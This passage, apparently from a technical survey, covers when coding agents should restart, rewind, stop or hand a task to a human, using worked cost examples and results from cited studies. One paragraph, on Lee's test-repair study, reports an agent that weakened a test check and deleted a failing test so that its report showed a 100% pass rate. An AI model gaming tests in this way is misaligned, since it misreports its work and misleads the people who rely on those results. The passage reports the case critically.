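The best cutoff in the table stops more than 99% of runs before they succeed. It still works because a few runs are extremely short and each failed run uses only 16 backtracks. On this problem, restarts cut the solution time from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. On a block-stacking problem, where Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail, restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

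Language model agents can't use such short cutoffs. A coding agent may need 20 steps to find the relevant files, so cutting it off sooner would be like restarting after the set-up round in the worked example.

### Choosing a cutoff without knowing the odds

In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out how to choose cutoffs for any randomised program that recognises a correct answer when it finds one. If the distribution of run times is known, the best plan is to use the same cutoff every time. If it is unknown, they recommend runs of these lengths:

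1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two runs of one length, the program makes a run of twice that length, so it spends about the same total time on each length. For example, the first seven runs are four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length gets four units of time. Whatever the best cutoff is, a fair share of the time goes to runs close to it.

If restarting at the best fixed cutoff takes expected time ℓ, this sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ · log ℓ. No other plan that starts without knowing the distribution can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

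In the worked example, the sequence takes about nine rounds on average with a unit of two rounds, close to the best fixed cutoff's average of eight. With a unit of one round, it takes about 14, because every run of length 1 ends after the set-up. An agent developer would therefore make the unit at least as long as a short successful run.

The guarantee assumes that the runs are independent. A cold restart of a deterministic loop repeats the same run, so the agent has to sample its output. Even with sampling, models strongly favor some outputs, so several fresh runs may make the same mistake. The guarantee also requires a reliable verifier, because an agent that accepts a wrong answer stops instead of restarting.

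### Fresh attempts or further repair

Adnan and Kuhn, who fitted the debugging decay curve, tested cold restarts on small programming tasks. When the curve predicted that a model had lost 50% or 80% of its initial effectiveness, they cleared the conversation and then gave the model only the original problem. Every model still had six attempts in total.

Llama 3.1 8B went from solving 72.6% of the problems to 82.3% with the earlier restart and 81.7% with the later one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B went from 84.1% to 92.1% and 90.2%, respectively. Across nine models, 16 of the 18 combinations of model and restart point improved. The two exceptions were Codestral and Devstral with the earlier restart, which each solved one fewer problem out of 164. The five models that had solved fewer than 85% of the problems gained 3 to 10 percentage points, while the other four changed by −0.6 to 3 points. Differences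 of one or two problems may be due to chance.

Restarts can also save tokens. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, and each step adds the same amount of text, two runs of 30 steps process about half as much text as one run of 60. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used 108,289 tokens without restarts and about 89,000 with them.

An agent could also skip repair and use its whole budget for independent attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. When the compute used for repair was counted, repair often had only a small advantage over drawing more fresh programs, and sometimes had none. Starting from many different programs helped more than repairing a few many times. Repair did better when a stronger model wrote the feedback, which suggests that repair was limited mainly by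 how well the model diagnosed its errors.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the choice between restarting and repairing also depends on the model's strength. Verma and Arimbur both found that fresh attempts beat repair for small models but not for larger ones, whose failed programs are more often worth fixing.

Independent sampling also requires a way to choose among the candidates. After ten attempts the agent has to pick one of ten, even if it has no reliable test. A repair loop has the same difficulty in deciding when to stop, but each revision can use what the last one revealed.

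### Tree search over repairs

The loop could also keep every program it has produced and choose which one to repair next, rather than always repairing the latest or starting from nothing. The programs then form a tree, in which each repair branches from the program it started from. *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a method called REx.

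Ozerova and Trofimova (2025), in *TGPR*, use the same selection rule. Each program receives a random score from a beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the loop repairs the program with the highest score. The distribution has two parameters:

a = 1 + C · R

b = 1 + C · (1 − R) + N

R is the program's quality, such as the share of tests it passes. N is the number of failed repairs that started from it, and C sets the weight given to quality. The average score is a/(a + b).

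For example, with C = 6, a version of the median function that passes two of three tests and has had four failed repairs has a = 5, b = 7 and an average score of 0.42. Another version that passes one test and has had no repairs has a = 3, b = 5 and an average of 0.38. The loop is still more likely to choose the first version, but after two more failed repairs that version's average falls to 0.36 and the loop begins to favour the second. The rule works like a gradual tabu list, since each failure makes a program less likely to be chosen without ruling it out. If the pool also includes an empty program, a cold restart is another option with its own score.

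REx solved more problems with fewer calls to the model than simpler ways of choosing what to repair. TGPR uses tree search only to generate training examples, because testing several candidates at every step would make ordinary use too slow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these examples solved 18.9% of problems on the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt, compared with 15.1% when trained by the same method without the tree. With ten attempts, it solved 46.7%, compared with 34.2%. These gains show that varied repairs make good training data, but they don't show whether a deployed agent should search a tree or start again.

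### Changing part of a good solution

Iterated local search keeps the best solution found so far and changes part of it rather than starting over. The method first improves a solution until it reaches a local optimum. It then makes a random change too large for the ordinary search to undo easily, improves the result, and either keeps the new optimum or returns to the old one.

Lourenço, Martin and Stützle argue in *Iterated Local Search* that random restarts become less useful as problems grow. Each restart leads to a different local optimum, but on large problems the quality of these optima clusters around an average, so exceptionally good ones are too rare to find by chance.

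Their results for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, show this effect. With 100 cities, restarts and iterated local search both found the best tour within two minutes. With 5,915 cities, the tours from random restarts were 6.9% longer than the best one, compared with 0.66% for iterated local search. A disturbed tour also needs far less improvement than a random one, so in the same two minutes the program completed 8,820 local searches from disturbed tours but 34 from random ones.

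The size of the change has to suit the problem. In one problem of assigning 30 facilities to locations, exchanging the locations of three facilities at a time gave a result 2.51% worse than the best known, while random restarts came within 0.77%. Exchanging about three quarters of the facilities at a time matched the best known result. Small changes also worked once the method no longer required an improvement before moving on.

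Programs with many requirements resemble the larger tours. If a fresh attempt meets each of ten requirements with an independent probability of 0.8, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. An agent that already meets nine would do better to keep that version and replace one part, for instance by deleting a single function from the patch and writing it again. If the faulty part depends on the others, the replacement has to be larger.

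### Offering the old edits to a new run

When the FailFast monitor raises an alarm, RestartSmart, by Wang and colleagues, restarts the same model with an empty history and a tool to inspect, apply or remove the old run's patch. The patch is not applied at first, and the prompt describes it as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt.

The agent may be halfway through a change when the alarm goes off, so the system doesn't always take the patch at that moment. It looks for the next edit and waits until five steps have passed without another. The patch leaves out files that the old run created, such as test scripts.

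The results below are the share of tasks solved, with the extra tokens in brackets. The target is the false-positive rate for which the researchers set the monitor:

| Model and target | No restarts | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% (+12.1%) | 52.2% (+36.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% (+17.8%) | 69.8% (+30.3%) |
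| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% (+7.2%) | 65.2% (+20.5%) |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

In the fourth row, 194 of the 500 runs were stopped. If left to continue, 114 of these would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Cold restarts rescued 23 of the failures but lost 22 of the successes, for a net gain of one. With the old edits available, restarts rescued 33 failures and lost 7 successes, for a net gain of 26.

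Of the 25 additional solved tasks, 15 came from recovering runs that false alarms had stopped before they could succeed, and 10 came from rescuing more runs that would have failed. A run that was about to succeed probably had a nearly correct patch, which the new run could adopt. A more accurate monitor would stop fewer such runs, so the advantage over a cold restart would shrink.

Waiting for the edits to settle also lets the stopped run do more work. When the researchers took the patch immediately at the alarm, restarts lost 15 of the 80 would-be successes instead of 7. Cold restarts lost 22, so the edits made before the alarm were useful too. But warm restarts used more than twice as many extra tokens as cold ones in this setting, and the comparison doesn't show how cold restarts would do with the same budget.

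### When to leave a run

Restarting at the right step would reduce the damage from false alarms. To measure the potential gain, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* repeatedly continued 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B from intermediate points and estimated V, the chance of succeeding by carrying on. The rule is to restart once R, the chance that a fresh run succeeds within the remaining steps, exceeds V by at least 0.10.

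In the worked example, with three rounds left, V is 0.26 and R is 0.34, a gap of 0.08. The agent would still wait a little longer, because the rule includes a margin for errors in the estimates.

Restarting the recorded runs at this point would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. The researchers then made 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. Of these restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The average restart point was step 7 of a possible 100.

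A fixed rule that restarts every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 percentage points, because it also ends runs that are going well. Having a strong model find the first mistake in each run and restarting there would also lower the success rate, by 3 to 8 points depending on which of four OpenAI models was the judge. The two newest judges also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

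The gain from 44% to 57% is closer to an upper bound than a realistic estimate. It assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would succeed, and measuring one run's chance of success took 331 continuations on average. For the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the estimated gain was only 5 percentage points, because its fresh runs seldom succeed either.

The measurements also show that in 35 of the 47 failures, the chance of success dropped most at or before the agent's first edit. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class. Of 32 continuations from before that step, 9 succeeded, and none from after it did. Undoing the later edits would not have helped unless the agent also abandoned the idea behind them.

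### Going back to an earlier step

A rewind returns the agent to an earlier step of the same run and keeps everything before it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and context at every step. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses a saved step and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which ideas turned out to be false. The system restores the files and context from that step, adds the note, and lets the agent continue. It cannot undo effects outside the agent's files, such as messages sent to other services.

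They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it always continued from its current state, and 87.8% with rewinding.

One task shows what a full restart can lose. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. When it continued from there, it could not recreate the originals and met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting from the beginning, with notes, restored the files but discarded the repaired library, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. When the agent instead rewound to the step just before the catalogue,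 it kept the repairs and completed the task.

Zhuang and colleagues gave a language model rules for writing these tasks from material in five existing benchmarks. Many of the tasks involve operations that an agent cannot easily undo, which favours rewinding. Rewinding had a smaller advantage on the original tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the five benchmarks. Agents completed 83.1% of those tasks when they rewound, 78.7% when they continued, and 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with notes.

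In one experiment, an agent was told to try a different approach after getting stuck in each of 50 runs. It completed 8% of the tasks when it had to continue from its current state and 30% when it could also rewind.

To see which parts of the system mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
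| The files do not go back | 43.9% |
| The context does not go back | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Rewinding without a note did worse than never rewinding. Returning to an earlier step without adding anything recreated the prompt that had led to the mistake, and because the model always used its most likely output, it would make the same mistake again. Gumaan saw the same effect after deleting failed commands. With random sampling, the note might matter less.

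The result for old context is harder to interpret. If the files are reverted but the context is kept, the context describes edits that no longer exist. The agent may then fail because its records are out of date, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment with old test reports, rather than because its earlier reasoning misleads it. The poor result for keeping the files while reverting the context is also hard to interpret, because the files contain edits that the context does not describe.

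### What should cross the restart

Carrying over edits has the best direct support, provided that the new agent can decline them. Edits that are already in the code are harder to ignore than a patch the agent is offered. In the RestartSmart experiments, all three models did better when offered the old patch than after a cold restart. The patch may contain the mistaken idea that ruined the first run, but the new agent can test the patch and remove it with one command.

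Facts that software has recorded are also fairly safe to carry over. A list of failed tests, with the version of the code they ran on, can save the new run from repeating them without including any claim about why they failed. In Dixit and colleagues' work, facts from the log made the agent's notes much more accurate but hardly raised the number of tasks it solved.

The old reasoning is the riskiest part to carry over, because so many runs fail through a wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues chose to carry over edits after noticing that text summaries led new runs back to the old line of thought. Cheng and colleagues found that some models did much worse when shown a failed draft, even one labelled as wrong.

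Other evidence favors carrying reasoning over. AgentRewind's notes, which were essential to its success, condense reasoning into a record of discarded ideas and possible alternatives. In Ye and colleagues' study of real bugs, retries that included the whole failed transcript did at least as well as plain ones. The web search agent in *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) keeps every thought and query but only the five most recent tool results in full. Its searches often fail because of their wording, so a list of past queries is useful even if the agent's overall idea was right.

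What the new run receives could therefore depend on the type of failure. If the agent had the right idea but chose the wrong command or query, the new run should get a short note about that choice. If the agent never found the cause, the safer default is to pass on the test results, offer the patch and leave out the explanation. The agent often can't tell which happened, so a system with budget for two restarts could include the note in only one of them.

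## Deciding when to stop

Bans, restarts and rewinds help a loop try something new, but they don't determine when it should stop. A loop may stop because the work is done, because the likely benefit of another round doesn't justify the resources it would use, or because the run has reached a hard limit on steps, tokens, money or time.

### When the work looks finished

Coding agents often keep working after their own tests pass. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and scored the intermediate patches with tests the agents never saw. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, yet in at least 80% of the runs the model submitted the patch it already had when that test passed.

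Stopping the first time the agent's own tests passed saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. On 386 new runs, waiting until the same patch had passed twice saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point, although the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. A pass is weak evidence that a patch is correct, partly because the agent chooses which tests to run. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed.

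The harm from stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues split the change in the solve rate into three factors:

change = −(share of runs stopped) × (share of those whose patch would later change) × (net repairs per change)

In SWE-agent, 40% of the runs stopped by the two-pass rule would have changed their patch later, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. The rule lowered the solve rate by 2.8 points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping raised the solve rate by 0.9 points.

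Asking the agent whether it had finished did not work. At its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B agreed to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its patch was already correct at least 61% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on its own runs, cut off at the second pass, worked better, reducing cost by 30% for an average loss of 1.2 points.

A passing test means even less if the agent can edit it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a team of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a large business web application. In one case, the repairing agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts any non-zero value. In another, it deleted the failing test on the seventh retry, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Both cases were among the seven groups of tests that the system counted as repaired. Lee recommends that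 software flag weakened checks and missing tests for a person to review.

An agent can also stop too soon. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests. The benchmark gives no credit for partial success, so the run scored zero. A user who could work with an almost complete compiler might still have wanted the agent to stop there.

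### When another try costs more than it is worth

Suppose a task has a 0.7 chance of being solvable by this agent. If it is, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and if it isn't, no try ever will. A try costs $2, a solution is worth $20, and the agent can tell when it has succeeded. After n failures, the chance that the task is solvable is:

0.7 · 0.6ⁿ / (0.7 · 0.6ⁿ + 0.3)

Multiplying this by 0.4 gives the chance that the next try succeeds, and multiplying again by $20 gives what that try is worth.

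| Failures so far | Chance that the task is solvable | Chance that the next try succeeds | Worth of the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.280 | $5.60 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.233 | $4.67 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.183 | $3.65 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.134 | $2.68 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.093 | $1.86 |

The next try is worth more than its $2 cost after three failures but less after four, so the agent should stop after the fourth. The $8 it has already spent makes no difference, because stopping won't bring it back.

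An agent that follows this rule solves 61% of its tasks and spends an average of $5.45 per task, for an average profit of $6.74. A limit of three tries would yield $6.43 and a limit of five $6.68, so a limit that is off by one reduces profit only slightly. A limit of ten would yield $4.44. With no limit, the agent would never stop retrying the 30% of tasks it cannot solve.

The right limit depends only moderately on the inputs. The agent should stop after three failures if the starting chance that the task is solvable were 0.5, and after seven if it were 0.9. Raising the value of a solution from $20 to $200 raises the limit only from four failures to nine, because each failure cuts the odds that the task is solvable by 40%. Developers can roughly estimate these probabilities from logs of earlier runs. If a human would take over after the agent stops, a success is worth only what it saves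 over handing the task to that person.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that early stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if it saves more than is lost to monitoring and to ending runs that would have succeeded. Its monitor, a group of small models, reads the last three steps of a run at regular intervals. On SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, it preserved 99% of the successes and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor raised that cost by 116.8%. Sol's checks cost $33.20 in total, compared with $0.44 for the small models.

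Cost per solved task can be a misleading target, though. On tasks from the more expensive SWE-bench Pro, the small monitor lowered this cost by 24.2% but lost about 40 of 144 successes. For each solution lost, it saved about 1.6 times the original average cost of a solution. If a solution is worth more than that to the user, the monitor does harm even though the cost per solved task fell.

### Looking one step ahead

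The rule in the example compares stopping now with making exactly one more try. This comparison is enough because each failure makes the next try less promising while the cost per try stays the same, so once a try isn't worth its cost, no later try will be either.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, shows that the one-step rule is optimal in any monotone problem with a fixed last round. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule calls for stopping, it would also call for stopping at every later stage, whatever happened in between.

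The proof works backwards. Suppose the one-step rule's condition for stopping is already met. In the second-to-last round, stopping is then at least as good as playing the last round, so reaching that round is worth no more than stopping there. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the present. Without a fixed last round, the theorem holds only under further conditions. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) calls the result a cornerstone of the theory.

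The one-step rule can fail when a step has no value in itself but makes a later one more valuable. In Ferguson's simplest example, the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 for stopping after one step, and 2 for stopping after two. The one-step rule stops at once because 1 is greater than 0, and so misses the reward of 2.

An agent faces the same problem when it could pay for information. Suppose it has failed four times and could spend $2 on adding diagnostic output to the program. This step cannot solve the task, so an agent following the one-step rule would not take it. But if the output raised the chance of success on a solvable task from 0.4 to 0.9, the next try would succeed with probability 0.232 × 0.9, or about 0.21, and be worth $4.18. The two steps together cost $4, so they are barely worth taking. A similar problem arises when a program has two faults and a single test, because fixing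 the first fault doesn't change the test result.

If the one-step rule calls for continuing, continuing is optimal whenever an optimal rule exists. Only its calls to stop can be wrong, so an agent can follow the rule until it calls for stopping and only then look two or more steps ahead. Even two steps may be too few. Ferguson gives a problem in which a statistician pays for each observation, and both the one-step and two-step rules call for stopping before the first. The statistician does better by taking one observation and then deciding whether to stop or go on to the 41st.

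### When the verifier makes mistakes

In the dollar example, the agent knew when it had solved the task. If the verifier is a language model, the agent may reject a correct candidate and damage it in the next repair. Wu and colleagues, who measured repair and damage rates in eight settings, designed a rule called VRR-Stop for this situation. ("VRR" stands for verify, repair, repeat.)

The rule asks the verifier for eight separate votes on each candidate. Let ρ₀ be the chance that it accepts an incorrect candidate, ρ₁ the chance that it rejects a correct one, and S the number of votes to accept. The votes change the odds that the candidate is correct:

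new odds = old odds × ((1 − ρ₁)/ρ₀)^S × (ρ₁/(1 − ρ₀))^(8 − S)

Converting these odds to a probability gives the belief b. The loop repairs the candidate if b is below α/(α + β), the value at which a repair is as likely to fix the candidate as to break it, and otherwise submits it. After a repair, the belief becomes (1 − β)b + α(1 − b), and the loop updates it again with eight new votes.

In the stress test, where the repairing model received altered problem statements, 70% of the first solutions were correct. The measured rates were ρ₀ = 0.364, ρ₁ = 0.177, α = 0.320 and β = 0.786, which put the boundary at 29%. A first solution with five of eight votes has a 75% chance of being correct, so the loop submits it. A solution with four votes has a 27% chance, so the loop repairs it. The correct $75 answer in the earlier example received four votes, so this rule would also have sent it for repair.

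The results on 500 school mathematics problems were:

| Rule | Correct at the end | Average repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Five rounds of repair | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stop once a majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |
| VRR-Stop with estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop's 60-point gain over five rounds comes almost entirely from repairing less. Its gain over no repair was 2.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to +4.8), which may be due to chance.

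With the true rates, the first decision is the same as a majority vote, which explains why those two rules score similarly. The version with estimated rates did better even though its estimate of ρ₀ was about 0.19 too low. That error makes each vote to accept look like stronger evidence, so the loop probably submitted more borderline solutions rather than repairing them, which helps when repair does mostly harm.

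The same kind of error was severe with Llama-3-8B. The model accepted 39% of correct solutions and 36% of incorrect ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. VRR-Stop estimates ρ₀ and ρ₁ without labels by assuming that the vote counts come from two groups of candidates, one correct and one incorrect. When both groups receive nearly the same votes, the method can't separate them. It estimated that the model rejected 7.7% of correct solutions, when the true figure was 60.9%. An earlier estimate from fewer examples was closer, at 27%.

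Suppose a correct solution receives three votes out of eight, which is typical for this verifier. The belief that it is correct stays at about 80% when calculated with the true rates, but falls to about 0.2% with the estimated ones, so the loop repairs a solution that is probably right. Repair damaged 94% of correct solutions in this setting, and VRR-Stop ended with 22.3% correct, compared with 80.3% for no repair. Wu and colleagues write that the faulty estimate inflated the belief, but under their own formula the estimate lowers it.

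A few dozen labelled examples can show, before the loop runs, whether the verifier accepts correct and incorrect candidates about equally often. If it does, its votes should not decide when to stop.

Repair and damage rates that change during a run are harder to handle. In the loop that rose to 87% and then collapsed when the problem statements changed, VRR-Stop reached only 69.3%. It used rates measured in the first round, which could not predict the change. Even in the ordinary loop, the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth.

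### Keeping the best candidate

A loop can store its best candidate and submit that one, which protects the result from a bad last round. Further rounds then cost money but cannot make the result worse, provided the verifier is reliable. An unreliable verifier may select a wrong candidate by chance, and every extra round adds another opportunity for that error.

VRR-Guard, Wu and colleagues' fallback for weak verifiers, therefore requires a margin. A new candidate replaces the stored one only if it receives at least five more votes out of eight. The rule needs no estimates of the verifier's error rates. Its results in four settings are below, where J is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect ones:

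| Setting | J | No repair | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary loop | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered statements | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, altered statements | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered statements | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

The margin accounted for most of the gain with Llama, where simply keeping the candidate with the most votes scored 45 points lower than VRR-Guard. If the votes are independent, even this verifier would let a wrong candidate replace a correct one in at most 3% of five-round runs.

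The margin also makes VRR-Guard very conservative. A first candidate with four votes can never be replaced, because a challenger would need nine. The rule therefore behaves much like no repair, and in the ordinary loop it lost almost half of the gain from five rounds. Its scores may also be slightly too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five using the same runs they report results on. VRR-Guard decides only which candidate to submit, so a loop that uses it still needs a rule for when to stop.

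How much a stored candidate helps depends on how often the agent spoils its work. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that lets the agent finish, then restores the last patch that passed its tests if no later edit passed. The rule gained at most 0.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B, which seldom changed a patch after it passed. Keeping the copy takes almost no effort, so even a small gain is worthwhile.

### Loops without an effective limit

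A stopping rule depends on estimates that may be wrong, so a loop also needs a limit that does not depend on them. Some published agents have no such limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects with IAL-Scan, a tool that checks Python code, without running it, for loops that can keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the prompt, with no effective limit. It raised 74 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects.

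That is about 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan covers only eight agent frameworks, and it missed seven loops that two other methods based on language models found. But a loop that could run forever may never do so in practice.

The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was an unlimited retry after an error. LiteRAG, for example, prompts a model for a plan and prompts it again whenever the software cannot read the answer, without counting the attempts. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. If the model returns nothing usable, the code adds a request for real output to the conversation and calls the model again, so each retry makes the prompt longer and more expensive.

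Some of these loops have an exit but no guarantee of reaching it. In the project Bisheng, for example, the loop ends when the model stops asking for web searches. Hou and colleagues do not count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output. They also check where a limit applies, because a cap on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop from restarting the agent.

Of 300 consecutive reports from Lee's test-repair system, 113 in a row contained no test that could run. One agent kept planning plausible tests, but the software could not extract any code from the coding agent's replies. Each repair cycle stopped at its limit of 16 retries, and then a new cycle began.

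Lee suggests a limit of six or seven retries, because every group of tests that the system counted as repaired took seven or fewer. The repair on the seventh retry was the one that deleted a test, so six would have been enough for the others. A lower retry limit would have shortened each cycle without preventing the next one. A limit on failed cycles would have ended the series. So would Lee's other proposal, which is to check that runnable code exists before trying to repair it.

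Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, running time and the size of the message history. Their code-scanning tool deliberately doesn't flag loops that have a limit but make no progress, because they can't be identified from the code alone. A loop limited to 10,000 rounds would pass the scan even if nearly all of those rounds were wasted.

### What a cap can and cannot judge

A hard cap works even if the model is overconfident, the verifier is broken or the stopping rule has a bug. A step cap ends a long series of small, useless actions, a token or money cap stops a few very expensive ones, and a time limit stops a command that hangs.

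*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands, $5 and 2,400 seconds. The other agent it tested, OpenCode, has no built-in step or cost limit, so only the time limit applied. In *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which agents edit programs that compete with each other, the limits were 30 turns and $1 per round. Agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns. If agents only ever reach one of several limits, that limit largely determines how much work they can do.

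A cap on turns can stop a run that is about to succeed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) first limited Kimi K3 to 60 turns on five software tasks. The limit cut off 112 runs, and 108 of them succeeded when repeated with a limit of 120. The 60-turn limit mostly cut off runs with brief task descriptions, which needed more turns, so keeping it would have distorted the comparison the experiment was designed to make.

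More steps can also bring no benefit. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent without written guidance about the code solved between 22.8% and 27.6% of tasks whether it had 25, 50, 100 or 200 steps. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens with 200 steps as with 25. Only measurements on one's own tasks can show which of these two situations applies.

Step caps can separate failures from successes to some extent. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer on average than successful ones for every agent it examined. On SWE-bench Verified, they were 82.5% longer for OpenHands but only 18.5% longer for SWE-agent, so a cap that ends many of SWE-agent's failed runs will also end many of its successful ones.

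Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a tight token cap in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*. Qwen3-Coder-30B repaired short Python programs with either a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, or only a hidden ceiling of 40,000. The tight cap lowered the share of runs that succeeded from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

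The number of tokens used per additional solution is a better guide to whether to keep the cap than the second comparison, which makes the cap look very favorable. Without the cap, the average run used 9,458 more tokens and was 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, so each additional solution took about 47,000 tokens. Removing the cap is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than that many tokens.

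An intermediate cap would probably work better than either extreme. A quarter of the uncapped runs reached the 40,000-token ceiling, and these must account for most of the average. On a smaller set of 18 tasks, the success rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. In a separate test, a weaker model succeeded in 11.1% of its 36 uncapped runs and none of its 108 capped runs, so a cap that suits one model may be useless for another.

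Nabi and colleagues also tested whether telling the agent its budget helps. With the same cap, 57.9% of runs succeeded when the prompt stated the budget, 60.7% when it contained an unrelated sentence of similar length, and 53.5% when it contained neither sentence. The gain from stating the budget probably had nothing to do with the budget, but this would not have been apparent without the unrelated sentence for comparison.

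Knowing the budget may matter more when the agent has to submit its work explicitly. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, agents tended to spend all their commands exploring and submit nothing until the researchers added a count of the commands used. Nabi and colleagues' agent returned a complete program in every round, so it could not finish with nothing submitted.

Software can avoid some of the waste at the cap without the agent's help. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, a reply that went over the cap ended the run before its program was tested. Testing that program and submitting the best one so far would have used no more of the model's tokens, and might have made some of those runs count as successes.

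## Handing the task to a human

An agent that would otherwise give up can escalate the task to a human or a stronger model, with an account of what it has tried, so the task may still get done. In the dollar example, giving up was worth nothing, so the agent kept going as long as the next try was worth more than its $2 cost. When someone else can take over, stopping is worth something, so the agent should stop sooner.

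### What a human changes in the calculation

Suppose a human takes over unfinished tasks for $12 each and solves 95% of them. Escalating is then worth 0.95 × $20 − $12 = $7. If the agent instead makes one more try, which succeeds with probability q, and escalates only if it fails, the result is worth 20q + 7(1 − q) − 2 dollars. This is more than $7 when q exceeds 2/13, or about 0.154. In general, another try pays if:

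q > c / (V − H)

c is the cost of a try, V is the value of a solution, and H is the value of escalation. When H = 0, the formula gives 0.1, the same threshold as without a human.

As calculated earlier, the chance that the next try succeeds is 0.183 after two failures and 0.134 after three. The agent should therefore hand the task to the human after the third failure. This rule earns an average of $9.59 per task and solves 98% of tasks. Sending every task straight to the human earns $7 per task, and the best rule without a human earns $6.74 and solves 61%.

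Delay, scarce attention and risky actions all move the threshold:

| Change to the example | Chance that a further try needs | Failures before escalating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 3 |
| The human can start only tomorrow, and the delay costs $4 | 0.118 | 4 |
| The human has to put off other work, which costs $5 | 0.111 | 4 |
| Each try keeps a user waiting, which costs $1 | 0.231 | 2 |
| Each try has a 3% chance of doing $50 of damage | 0.269 | 1 |

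If the possible damage were $100, the threshold would be 0.385 and the agent should escalate before its first attempt. It may be cheaper to let the agent work freely and ask for approval only before a step it cannot undo, such as deleting data.

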